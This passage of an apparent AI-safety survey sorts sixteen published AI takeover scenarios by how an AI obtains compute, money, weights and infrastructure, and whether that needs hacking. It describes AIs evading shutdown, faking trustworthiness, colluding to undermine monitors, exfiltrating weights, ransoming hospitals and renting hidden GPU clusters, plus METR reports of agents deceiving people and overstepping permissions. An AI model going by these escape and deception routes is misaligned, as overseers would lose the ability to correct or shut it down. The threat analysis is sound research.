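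This change affects which computers need protecting. An AI that steals compute directly has to find a badly guarded data centre with powerful GPUs, but one that demands a ransom can attack any organisation able to pay, such as a hospital, even if it has no GPUs. Better security at data centres would not prevent those attacks. A ransom of $1 million would rent about 114 GPUs for a year at a dollar an hour each.

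The AI might also write ransomware and sell it to criminals. It wouldn't break into victims' computers itself, but this income would depend on its customers being able to.

### Whether anyone could block the purchase

Wages and ransoms are useful to an AI only if somebody will sell it compute. People who work on AI safety disagreed about this in the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Autonomous replication and adaptation means that an AI gets its own resources, copies itself and copes with new obstacles without human help. Segerie, who co-wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum*, called it one of his main reasons for worry and wanted a treaty to stop such systems from spreading.

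In Segerie's account, the AI replicates by renting machines from a cloud provider. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour and the AI can reliably earn that much, its copies can pay for more copies, and their number grows exponentially. Segerie expected the growth to level off eventually, but thought that even a stable population could be very hard to get rid of.

One critic replied that such AIs would always be hiding from people trying to shut them down, and would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute. Once they spent large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The critic agreed that it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute.

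Another participant doubted that, because developers commonly rent servers with eight H100 GPUs, and blocking an AI would mean controlling who can rent or buy them. The participant guessed that a powerful model's weights might take up five terabytes. Each server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the AI would need between eight and twelve of them, linked by an ordinary data-centre connection. Someone else in the discussion said they had rented three the week before without any identity checks. This is a single anecdote, but three servers would be at least a quarter of what the AI would need.

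Hjalmar Wijk, an AI researcher, assumed the AI had money and asked what else could stop it. It would still have to buy or rent GPUs, set them up and maintain them if it didn't use a cloud provider, and avoid the people looking for it. He thought all of this was possible without superhuman ability. The AI could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or recruit them to found fake AI start-ups that order GPUs. It could put the machines in countries with looser rules or in ordinary office buildings. If it split itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, the police could find one without finding the rest. He pointed out that governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks and insurgent groups completely.

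Wijk claimed only that people might struggle to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability, even with a concerted effort. He didn't claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as people guarded newer chips more closely. He also agreed that these skills alone would probably not make an AI capable of takeover.

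His view is therefore closer to the critic's than it first appears. Governments could deny a rogue AI most of the world's compute and still fail to find its last few servers. The remaining dispute is whether an AI confined to those servers would matter.

The participant who doubted that purchases were easy to block thought hidden AIs could undermine a slowdown in AI development, which people may one day want. Governments can find companies and make them stop, because companies need employees and large buildings, but hidden AIs could keep improving themselves and overtake the companies. The participant guessed that powerful AIs on the loose might make a serious slowdown attempt 20% less likely to succeed. The critic answered that governments able to coordinate a slowdown of that size could also severely restrict rogue AIs, and that the more such AIs did, the easier they would be to detect.

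The critic also objected that buying compute is too easy to be a good sign of danger. The critic first said most people could do it, then accepted that it probably took a decent software engineer. Either level of skill is well below that needed for the expert or superhuman hacking the critic expected in the more plausible threats. On this view, an AI could pay for every server it uses and still have to break into computers to become a serious danger.

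The critic also worried about AIs that would never have to buy anything. While a rogue AI struggled to pay for its servers, companies would be running millions of other models on far better hardware, and some of those might also be misaligned. People would have deployed them deliberately and given them sensitive work, including developing more capable AI.

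## The view that people will hand over compute and infrastructure

An AI that works for a large company already runs on that company's GPUs, and the company pays for the electricity. Some authors therefore see little need for an AI to steal or buy resources. In their accounts, developers, customers and governments keep giving AI systems more compute and authority because the systems do good work, and by the time people want to take them back, they can't.

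A developer can also supply far more compute than an AI could hide. Sable's secret cluster of 2,000 GPUs would cost about $17.5 million a year to rent. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026, more than 2,000 times as much. By mid-2028, OpenBrain's AI has complete control of the company's compute.

### Systems that gain influence by being useful

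Paul Christiano made an early case for this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gets the upper hand was probably wrong, and he described two slower problems.

In the first scenario, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented, so an AI assigned to improve the statistics may suppress complaints and hide the force's failures. Investors may own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers trick them into thinking they have any influence. People can correct bad measures for a while, but eventually the whole system becomes too complicated for them to fix by their own reasoning. A country that stops using the system falls behind economically and militarily.

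In this scenario, companies, investors, police forces and legislators hand over decisions to AI because its measured results are better than people's. The scenario doesn't require any of the AI systems to seek power.

Christiano's second problem is that some AI systems might seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well, because doing so gets it more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. Early on, they would make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to make people happier. Giving more influence to systems that seem trustworthy wouldn't solve the problem, because seeming trustworthy would then be the best way to gain influence.

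He imagined two ways this could end. In one, a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail, and their failures spread to others. Influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because they can gain more by controlling what is left. In the other, there is no visible breakdown before military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Their attempts to respond fail for the same reason.

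The cyberattack is replaceable under the removal test, since a natural disaster would serve the same purpose, and Christiano doesn't say that an AI would launch it. The quieter ending includes no break-in. AI systems do commit crimes in his account. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, but only after people have put an AI in charge of it.

This view assumes that AI spreads widely through society before the crisis. If AI improved very fast, Christiano expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same problems occurring inside a single AI lab.

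### Losing control without a power grab

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people want.

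Companies would hand AI the decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring. A company that kept close human oversight would be slower than its competitors and might go out of business. Investors would prefer companies run by AI because a new copy of an AI needs only compute to run on, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay social security contributions for people and follow rules on wages and safety, and few such rules apply to AI.

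Governments would hand over administration, policing, defence and some of the work of writing and interpreting laws, partly to keep up with other countries. Rulers might also like officials who don't take bribes or build power bases.

In the extreme case, AI-run businesses would outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. They could outbid everyone else for a power company's electricity, so they wouldn't have to hack the company to get it. Companies might also stop maintaining infrastructure that people need to survive, because people would have too little money to make that worthwhile.

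Computer intrusion plays no part in this account. Kulveit and colleagues mention cyberattacks only as an example of a different risk, the deliberate misuse of AI. They also say the outcome doesn't require AI systems to scheme.

This makes it a borderline case of AI takeover. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked, and only the economy or the state as a whole would have goals that nobody intended. People would still have lost control permanently, and even a president might be unable to reverse it. Someone who reserves "takeover" for a misaligned AI could reasonably call it another kind of disaster. Either way, better computer security wouldn't prevent it.

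### How OpenBrain gives up control

The AI in *AI 2027* wants power. The scenario has two endings, and in the "race" ending, people give up control in stages.

| When | Who hands over control | What the AI gets | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 | OpenBrain | Cybersecurity and much of the company's daily work | Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker, and the company fears Chinese spies |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives | Permission for Agent-4 to keep working, which lets it design its successor, Agent-5 | A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind |
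| November 2027 | OpenBrain | More autonomy in areas such as power plants, data centres, lobbying and defence research | Agent-5 offers a decisive victory over China |
| 2028 | The US military | A large role in the armed forces and the arms industry, with fewer people in the loop | Agent-5 convinces officers that China is building terrifying weapons |
| 2028 | The US and Chinese governments | Central planning of new industrial zones | Both want to build weapons faster |
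| 2029 to 2030 | Governments around the world | More zones, and then land outside them | There are trillions of dollars to make, and AI has captured governments and the media |

Agent-4 could probably break into other computers. OpenBrain's safety team had already found that a much weaker model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it has more to gain by staying. As long as it seems aligned, OpenBrain will keep trusting it with more work, including the design of the next model.

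In this story, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee still votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because six members are more afraid of China than of the AI. The handover therefore doesn't depend on a complacent public.

The takeover in Kokotajlo et al.'s scenario doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion either. "AI 2027" says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

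Humans commit the most important break-in, when Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027 with the help of an insider's login. The theft later helps Agent-4, the American AI. It keeps DeepCent close behind, which is the main argument against stopping Agent-4, and it makes OpenBrain more worried about hackers, which is a reason to let Agent-4 run the company's security.

Another source of pressure could probably have replaced the theft, though. OpenBrain also has American competitors, which are three to nine months behind at the start of the story. Pressure from them might have led to the same vote, although it would have been harder to argue that national security depended on it.

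The AI's own sabotage is harder to classify. OpenBrain uses older models to watch the newer ones, but Agent-4 colludes with Agent-5, which undermines a monitoring system it largely designed. This is an abuse of trust by an insider if OpenBrain gave Agent-5 permission to change that system, but an intrusion, like U3's takeover of its developer's machines, if Agent-5 got into parts that were off limits. The story doesn't give enough detail to tell which. Either way, the sabotage has to work, because in late 2027 people could still shut Agent-5 down if they discovered what it was doing.

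### Disrupting a power grid and running one

The argument that people will hand over resources is strongest for infrastructure, because breaking into a power grid or a factory is much easier than operating it for years.

Hackers have disrupted infrastructure several times. In December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to more than 200,000 customers. Staff restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment on by hand. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In 2021, criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it after about five days.

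These attacks did real damage, and Colonial paid a ransom of more than $4 million. But none left the attackers in control of a working grid, enrichment plant or pipeline. The owners still had the staff, the spare parts and physical access to the sites.

A capable AI might do better than those attackers by finding more flaws, attacking many sites at once and coming back after each repair. It would still run into the same problem, because a grid needs constant work that software can't do. Transformers fail, trees fall on power lines, and power stations need fuel. Somebody has to send out repair crews, and the crews have to be willing to go. If the crews learned that an intruder was giving the orders, they could switch to manual control, as the Ukrainians did, or stay at home.

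An AI that the owners have put in charge doesn't have this problem. In *AI 2027*, investors put trillions of dollars into the new industrial zones, and people who have lost their jobs move there for the high pay. Agent-5 tells them how to build the factories, step by step, through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month, and the AI is well on its way to replacing the people it needed to get started.

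That takes time, even in a fast-moving scenario. The zones' output would double about once a year if they had to grow without outside trade, according to the scenario's own estimate, so growing tenfold would take more than three years. An AI that had seized the first factories by hacking would have to defend them for that long, without new investors or willing workers, while the owners and probably an army tried to take them back.

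An AI could use intrusion to force people to run infrastructure for it. It might threaten a power company with repeated blackouts unless the staff obeyed. Ransomware gangs already make threats like this, but they ask for one payment and leave. An AI that wanted obedience for years would have to break in again each time the company repaired its systems, and the company would have a strong reason to go back to manual controls.

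Disruption might be enough if the AI needed it only briefly. In Steinhardt's scenario, a physics-obsessed model attacks power grids and communications so that people can't shut it down. But the data centres that run an AI also need electricity, and their backup generators need fuel deliveries, so a blackout becomes more of a threat to the AI itself the longer it lasts.

Hacking could help an AI win a crisis lasting days, but to control infrastructure for years, it would need people to cooperate, at least until it had enough robots to replace them. These people wouldn't have to know they were working for an AI, since a repair crew that gets its orders from the usual company app has no particular reason to ask who wrote them.

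### What developers have delegated so far

AI developers have gone further than most companies in handing work to AI agents. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes these agents as doing "significant engineering work at AI companies". When the results are easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws, agents finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a test that METR built with the research group Epoch, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

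METR ran some of these tests itself, but it relied partly on the companies for information about daily work inside them. The claim that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code also comes from the company itself, in a statement to the US securities regulator.

None of this measures how much authority the agents have. An agent can write most of a company's software while people still decide what to build and what to release. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute in June 2027, but removing the human researchers would still slow its research by half. Real agents seem less independent than that. METR found them much weaker at tasks that need strategic judgement, stealth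 or an understanding of what an opponent will do.

An agent would also need those skills to take more than its developer gave it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its agents. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

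METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The evidence on motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish them or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain power in the long term. It also found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail.

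A rogue deployment of this kind falls between the break-in view and the handover view. The agents wouldn't have to break into the company from outside, because they already run inside it. But they would be using compute that nobody had agreed to give them. METR's findings suggest that in early 2026, a company that noticed the deployment could have taken the compute back.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The companies agreed to take part on generous terms, which let them withdraw without explanation before approving the release of their private information and redact what they had shared. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, though it stands by those conclusions.

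The assessment is also getting old, since the agents it covered predate the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### When people try to take control back

If people give an AI its compute, they can also take it away. If its developer cut off access, the AI might have to break into other computers to keep running, so handover removes the need for intrusion only if nobody withdraws access in time to stop a takeover.

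In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-5 concludes in December 2027 that it could plausibly launch a coup, but decides against it because people could still probably "pull the plug". Instead, it keeps advising officials and trading favours. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. By the middle of 2028, officials accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends, and the monitoring no longer works.

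In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the chance might disappear. He imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People who wanted to reverse this would have nobody else to do the work, and the AIs could stop them anyway. He said that nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose the change.

Once people depend on AI, it becomes hard to switch off well before it could resist by force. A company that switched off its agents would have to rehire people who might have lost the relevant skills, while its competitors kept using their own agents. Kulveit and colleagues add that attempts to fix the problem in one place can make it worse in another. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI companies, people are better off for a while. But they have less power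 to demand anything from the government, because it no longer needs their taxes and they need its payments.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts like this one leave out too much of what people would do. He says gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and include only feedback loops that make things worse, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

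He also argues that expectations alone can change the outcome. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take control might start a major conflict over it long before any AI is capable of taking control.

This is a fair criticism of how little conflict there is in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. The criticism is weaker against *AI 2027*, where there is plenty of opposition, which loses a close vote. Jedlička himself lists some forces that would help the AI, such as people's attachment to it and the difficulty of changing course once a society has started on one. In *AI 2027*, officials who use Agent-5 every day feel that losing it would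 be like losing both their laptop and their best friend.

If Jedlička is right that people would resist, intrusion matters more. Resistance makes it more likely that somebody will cut off an AI's access while it is still weak enough for that to work, and an AI in that position can't rely on people to hand over compute and infrastructure.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published on the AI Futures Project's blog, is a story about this situation. It begins in much the same world as the group's earlier *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4, which accepted being shut down in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, no longer does.

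This time Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain may catch it, so it plans to leave. It could copy out its own weights, but it keeps that as a last resort because it would then have little compute, no alibi and no powerful allies. It already helps run OpenBrain's security, and Chinese hackers often try to steal the company's models. Agent-4 lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. Copies of it are soon running at DeepCent, where it forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI.

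The US president later orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. DeepCent also becomes suspicious and freezes its copies, but by then Agent-4 has secretly sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

The race ending and this story start with the same misaligned AI, Agent-4. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running, so it never needs anyone to steal its weights, whereas in this story it expects a shutdown and relies on human hackers to steal them. To prevent the theft, better security at OpenBrain would have had to stop both the hackers and the AI that was helping to guard against them.

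Even after the theft, Agent-4 wants far more compute than mining farms can provide, and it decides that governments are the best place to get it. It leaks its weights onto the public internet and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that with its help they could catch up. Most of these countries have no comparable AI of their own and are afraid of being left behind. Agent-4 hopes they will run it on their national data centres and give it access to critical infrastructure and military technology. If they don't give it that access, it is prepared to hack into the infrastructure and military technology itself.

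## The scenarios compared resource by resource

The table below applies the removal test to sixteen accounts of breaking in, buying and handover. Some, such as Amodei's warning and the self-sovereign agent, stop well short of a takeover but describe how an AI would get resources. The labels and the sorting are our own.

If an AI takes several steps to get one resource, the cell shows the step that depends most on intrusion. A break-in that the author mentions but sets aside doesn't count. "Absent" also covers cases where an AI's owners willingly keep running it. "Not stated" means the author doesn't explain how the AI gets the resource, or the resource plays no part in the scenario.

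| Scenario | Compute | Money | Weights | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's physics model | Required | Not stated | Not stated | Required |
| Steinhardt's cyberweapon | Required | Not stated | Absent | Required |
| Magma's model (HLAI scenario) | Replaceable | Replaceable | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clippy | Required | Replaceable | Required | Not stated |
| U3 | Required | Absent | Absent | Replaceable |
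| Amodei's swarm | Required | Not stated | Not stated | Required |
| The oDesk freelancer | Absent | Replaceable | Not stated | Not stated |
| Self-sovereign agent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not stated |
| Sable | Replaceable | Replaceable | Required | Absent |
| Agent-2 copies living on ransoms | Replaceable | Required | Not stated | Not stated |
| Segerie's replicating AI | Absent | Absent | Not stated | Not stated |
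| Christiano's systems that chase measurable targets | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Christiano's influence-seekers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Gradual disempowerment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agent-4 and Agent-5 in the race ending | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agent-4 on the run | Not stated | Not stated | Required | Replaceable |

### Cells that are open to dispute

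To get compute, Magma's model and the Agent-2 copies could rent GPUs instead of hacking into them. The oDesk writer considered a botnet but thought renting was more likely. Clippy buys its first extra compute but has no substitute for the billion devices it hacks. An escaped Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers, and the AI Futures Project doesn't say whether Agent-4 pays them or breaks in.

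Clippy and Magma's model could both have made money honestly. Someone who thinks the bank hacks mattered more to Magma's model as a lesson than as a source of cash could still call them required. The oDesk writer's stock-market plan depends on reading everyone's messages, but freelancing would also bring in money. The self-sovereign agent might turn to phishing, but its design doesn't rely on it. Ransomware is the only income named for the Agent-2 copies, but it is named only as an example. On a lenient reading it is replaceable, and then no cell in the money column would be marked required.

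Sable's label in the weights column is based on the break-in to replace Sable-mini's weights, the only step in the column that isn't about escaping. Sable could get its own file out without hacking. U3 gives its weights to an informant who already has access to the company, and a government deliberately launches Steinhardt's cyberweapon, so neither needs a break-in to escape. Human hackers steal the weights of Agent-4 on the run. Its fallback was to copy them out itself, which OpenBrain hadn't allowed either. If Agent-4 could have done that with access it already had, its cell would be labeled replaceable.

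Amodei's swarm and Steinhardt's cyberweapon count under infrastructure as well as compute because they take so many devices away from the public. Clippy's hacked devices keep working for their owners, so they count only as compute. U3 causes a war by sending a false military order, but it expects it would win without one. An escaped Agent-4 hopes governments will give it access and will hack if they don't. In Sable's scenario, according to SuperSummary, a plague kills so many workers that resistance to automation disappears, and factories start building robots to replace the dead workers.

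### The counts

Five of the sixteen accounts require intrusion for compute, more than for any other resource. Three require it for weights, three for infrastructure, and one for money.

Intrusion is absent seven times each for compute, money and weights, and five times for infrastructure. Six accounts don't explain how the AI gets its weights. Among the ten that do, seven involve no intrusion, the highest share for any resource. That figure makes escape look easier than it is, because four of those seven AIs never need to leave their owners' machines, and in the other three, people launch the AI or carry its weights out.

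Money is the resource an AI can most often get without breaking into computers. Eleven of the twelve scenarios that explain where the money comes from include a source that needs no intrusion. For compute, the figure is ten out of fifteen.

The three scenarios that require intrusion for infrastructure all involve disrupting it or taking it away from people. None of them involves an AI that hacks into a power grid and then runs it for years.

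### How the definition changes the counts

| What counts as intrusion | Compute | Money | Weights | Infrastructure | Total required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access only | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Also false names and scams | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Also misuse of granted access to gain a resource | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Unauthorized access, except with stolen passwords | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

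Counting fraud as intrusion changes the comparison little if fraud means only false names and scams. The Agent-2 copies rent compute by "semi-legitimate" means, which probably involves lying about who they are, so they would no longer have a way to get compute that doesn't count as intrusion. U3's scams would also count, but the income from them would be replaceable because U3 also trades on financial markets.

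A broader definition of fraud would change the results much more. Agent-4 and Christiano's influence-seekers get everything they have by seeming trustworthy. If that counted as fraud, and fraud counted as intrusion, intrusion would be required in eight more cells. Intrusion would then include most of what people mean by handing over control to a misaligned AI.

If misuse of granted access counts as intrusion, the scenarios depend on intrusion as much for weights as for compute. U3's gift to the informant would then be an intrusion, and so would Agent-4's work on its successor in the race ending, because OpenBrain assigns Agent-4 that work and Agent-4 uses it to pass on its own goals. The money rating for Christiano's influence-seekers would also change, but only to "replaceable". *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by AI safety researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of an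 AI-run corporation that steals the money it manages, but such a system could also keep earning money for its owners.

Leaving out stolen passwords doesn't change the number of required cells. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese attackers use an insider's administrator login, but they also exploit a hardware weakness to extract encryption keys. Hackers later steal Agent-4 in much the same way. Clippy's phishing would no longer count if the emails were meant to steal logins, but that theft was already replaceable. The other stories mostly involve software flaws or don't describe how the AI got in. Real break-ins can be simpler, as when Anthropic's early model used a password it had found.

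### Sable's 2,000 GPUs

This cell's label depends on whether Sable could get all 2,000 GPUs without breaking into computers. Only one of its four possible methods, diverting capacity from existing server farms, would provide GPUs directly.

Sable would be committing an intrusion if it entered a server farm without permission. But its copies already work inside large corporations, so one of them could run extra jobs on its company's machines, which would be misuse of granted access.

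The other three (cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud and blackmail) would raise money for GPUs. Sable could take cryptocurrency by intrusion, emptying a wallet with a stolen key, or by fraud, tricking the owner into sending the coins. Similarly, it could log in to a bank account with a stolen password or send a company a fake invoice.

Sable could do without the intrusion, because it could find material for blackmail in files that its employers gave it to read. At a dollar per GPU per hour, 2,000 GPUs cost $1.44 million for 30 days. A few wealthy victims could pay that, although somebody would still have to rent or sell the GPUs to Sable.

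However, SuperSummary is inconsistent about the methods. Its analysis of the same chapters says Sable financed the GPUs through cryptocurrency theft and blackmail, and doesn't mention the other two methods. In that version, a break-in might have paid for some of the GPUs, but more blackmail could have raised the same money.

The label also stays the same if fraud counts as intrusion, because blackmail doesn't require deception. It would change only if every crime counted as intrusion, since the list includes no legal option.

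In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they were trying to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. A scenario that lists many options will usually be rated "replaceable", since only one of them has to work without a break-in. Steinhardt gave his physics model a single method, which led to a rating of "required", but he may not think hacking is any more necessary than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

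### Earlier ways of sorting the scenarios

Clarke and Martin's *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021) uses three main variables: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems have.

DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) sorted published accounts by why an AI ends up with the wrong goals and how that leads to catastrophe. One possible cause is specification gaming, in which training rewards behaviour that people didn't want. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which the rewards are fine but the AI learns a different goal and pursues it competently in new situations. The catastrophe comes either from an AI that seeks power or from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

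Under this scheme, Clippy and Agent-4 in the race ending would both be power-seeking systems, though Clippy hacks its way out and Agent-4 keeps getting more responsibility. We therefore can't tell from a scenario's category whether better computer security would prevent it. An account of power-seeking may not even mention hacking. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose examples of strategies are new weapons, better AI models, disinformation, lobbying and cooperation with other AIs.

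*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls the DeepMind scheme inadequate because it misses differences between the technical causes, but more detail about causes wouldn't show where an AI gets its GPUs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scheme that is more useful here because it includes whether humans, AI or both are acting. That would pick out Agent-4's escape from OpenBrain, in which humans do the hacking and the AI lets them.

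### Why the counts aren't probabilities

The sixteen accounts are a small, non-random sample. Writers choose what to assume about the technology and the AI's motives, and those assumptions can determine in advance how the AI gets resources.

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked readers how an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control substantial physical resources. Their proposals relied on computer intrusion to very different degrees. One reader thought a chain of break-ins was most likely. The AI would search each computer it captured for passwords and software signing keys, until it could send out a malicious update under a large software company's name. Another suggested that the AI could get everything legally by running a very successful business. A third complained that without stated assumptions,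 MIRI was basically asking for horror stories.

The accounts also aren't independent. Steinhardt and Christiano wrote two each, and three rows share the fictional world of *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander had help from Daniel Kokotajlo in writing *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, a set of scenarios based on a forecast in which people hand much of the economy to AI. The two later worked together on *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, who had done research at MIRI. Agreement between these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than if strangers had reached the same conclusion.

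A story also has to follow one path, even if its author thinks many others would work. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures". Yudkowsky and Soares say Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable could then easily have become superintelligent. They find this entirely plausible, but thought readers would find such a fast story less plausible. That version would have skipped the stolen weights, the 2,000 GPUs and the break-in at Galvanic, and Sable's row might have had no cells marked required or replaceable.

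Retelling a story can change its details too. AI in Context had 40 minutes for its video about Sable and wanted the AI to resemble current models. In the book, Sable influences its training by repeating certain thoughts, while in the video it retrains itself directly. If Galvanic hadn't allowed Sable to retrain itself, the change could add an intrusion to a step that had none in the book.

The table also leaves out break-ins that don't provide any of the four resources. For example, Sable sabotages rival companies' AI training but can't reach some military labs because their networks have no outside connection. Worried about rival AIs, it then considers ways to weaken human control and settles on the virus, so the labs' good security doesn't prevent the takeover.

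In 5 of the 16 accounts, the AI has to break into computers to get compute. This 31% share depends on which stories people have written, so it isn't the probability that a real takeover would require such intrusion. Ten more stories about botnets would raise the share to 15 of 26 without changing the actual risk.

People who want a probability have to estimate it another way. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split the argument for an AI catastrophe into six claims and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones held. This gave him about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but none of his claims is about how the AI gets its resources. Clarke and Martin used a survey of experts on the likelihood of different kinds of AI catastrophe to estimate that their own scenarios covered between half and three quarters of the total probability.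 Asking experts how likely an AI would be to need a break-in for each resource would give better evidence than counting stories.

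## Whether an AI could rent enough compute or would have to seize it

An AI can get the compute it needs without breaking into computers only if it can afford to rent that much and someone will rent it out. Renting enough would cost about half a million dollars in one takeover scenario and billions in others.

### What the GPUs would cost

At $2 per GPU-hour, 2,000 GPUs cost about $35 million a year to rent, and 200,000 cost about $3.5 billion. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price, the same rentals would cost about $52 million and $5.2 billion a year.

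The price also depends on the customer and the chip. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers paid $2.74 an hour in completed rentals in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At the advertised rate, 2,000 H100s would cost about $62 million a year. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more. Nvidia's B300 was $10.85 an hour in November, so 2,000 of them would cost about $190 million a year.

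A much smaller model can run on a single GPU. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The table below uses that price range for the first row and $2.95 an hour for the others, regardless of which GPU each author had in mind. Clippy's row is calculated backwards from the $50 million an hour that Clippy spends in the story.

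| What the AI runs | GPUs | For how long | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | A year | $9,000 to $18,000 |
| One copy of a five-terabyte model | 64 to 96 | A year | $1.7 million to $2.5 million |
| Steinhardt's physics model, 2,600 copies | About 1,000 | A week | $500,000 |
| Sable's overnight run at Galvanic | 200,000 | Ten hours | $6 million |
| Sable's hidden cluster | 2,000 | A year | $52 million |
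| U3's hidden clusters | 10,000 | A year | $260 million |
| Clippy's rented cloud | About 17 million | Eight hours | $400 million |

Whether an AI could rent enough compute depends as much on how long it needs the GPUs as on how many it needs. In Steinhardt's story, a physics model does fifty years of work in a week, on compute that would rent for about half a million dollars. The removal test labels the model's break-ins required, but that label fits the story better than the market, because a model with half a million dollars could have rented the compute instead.

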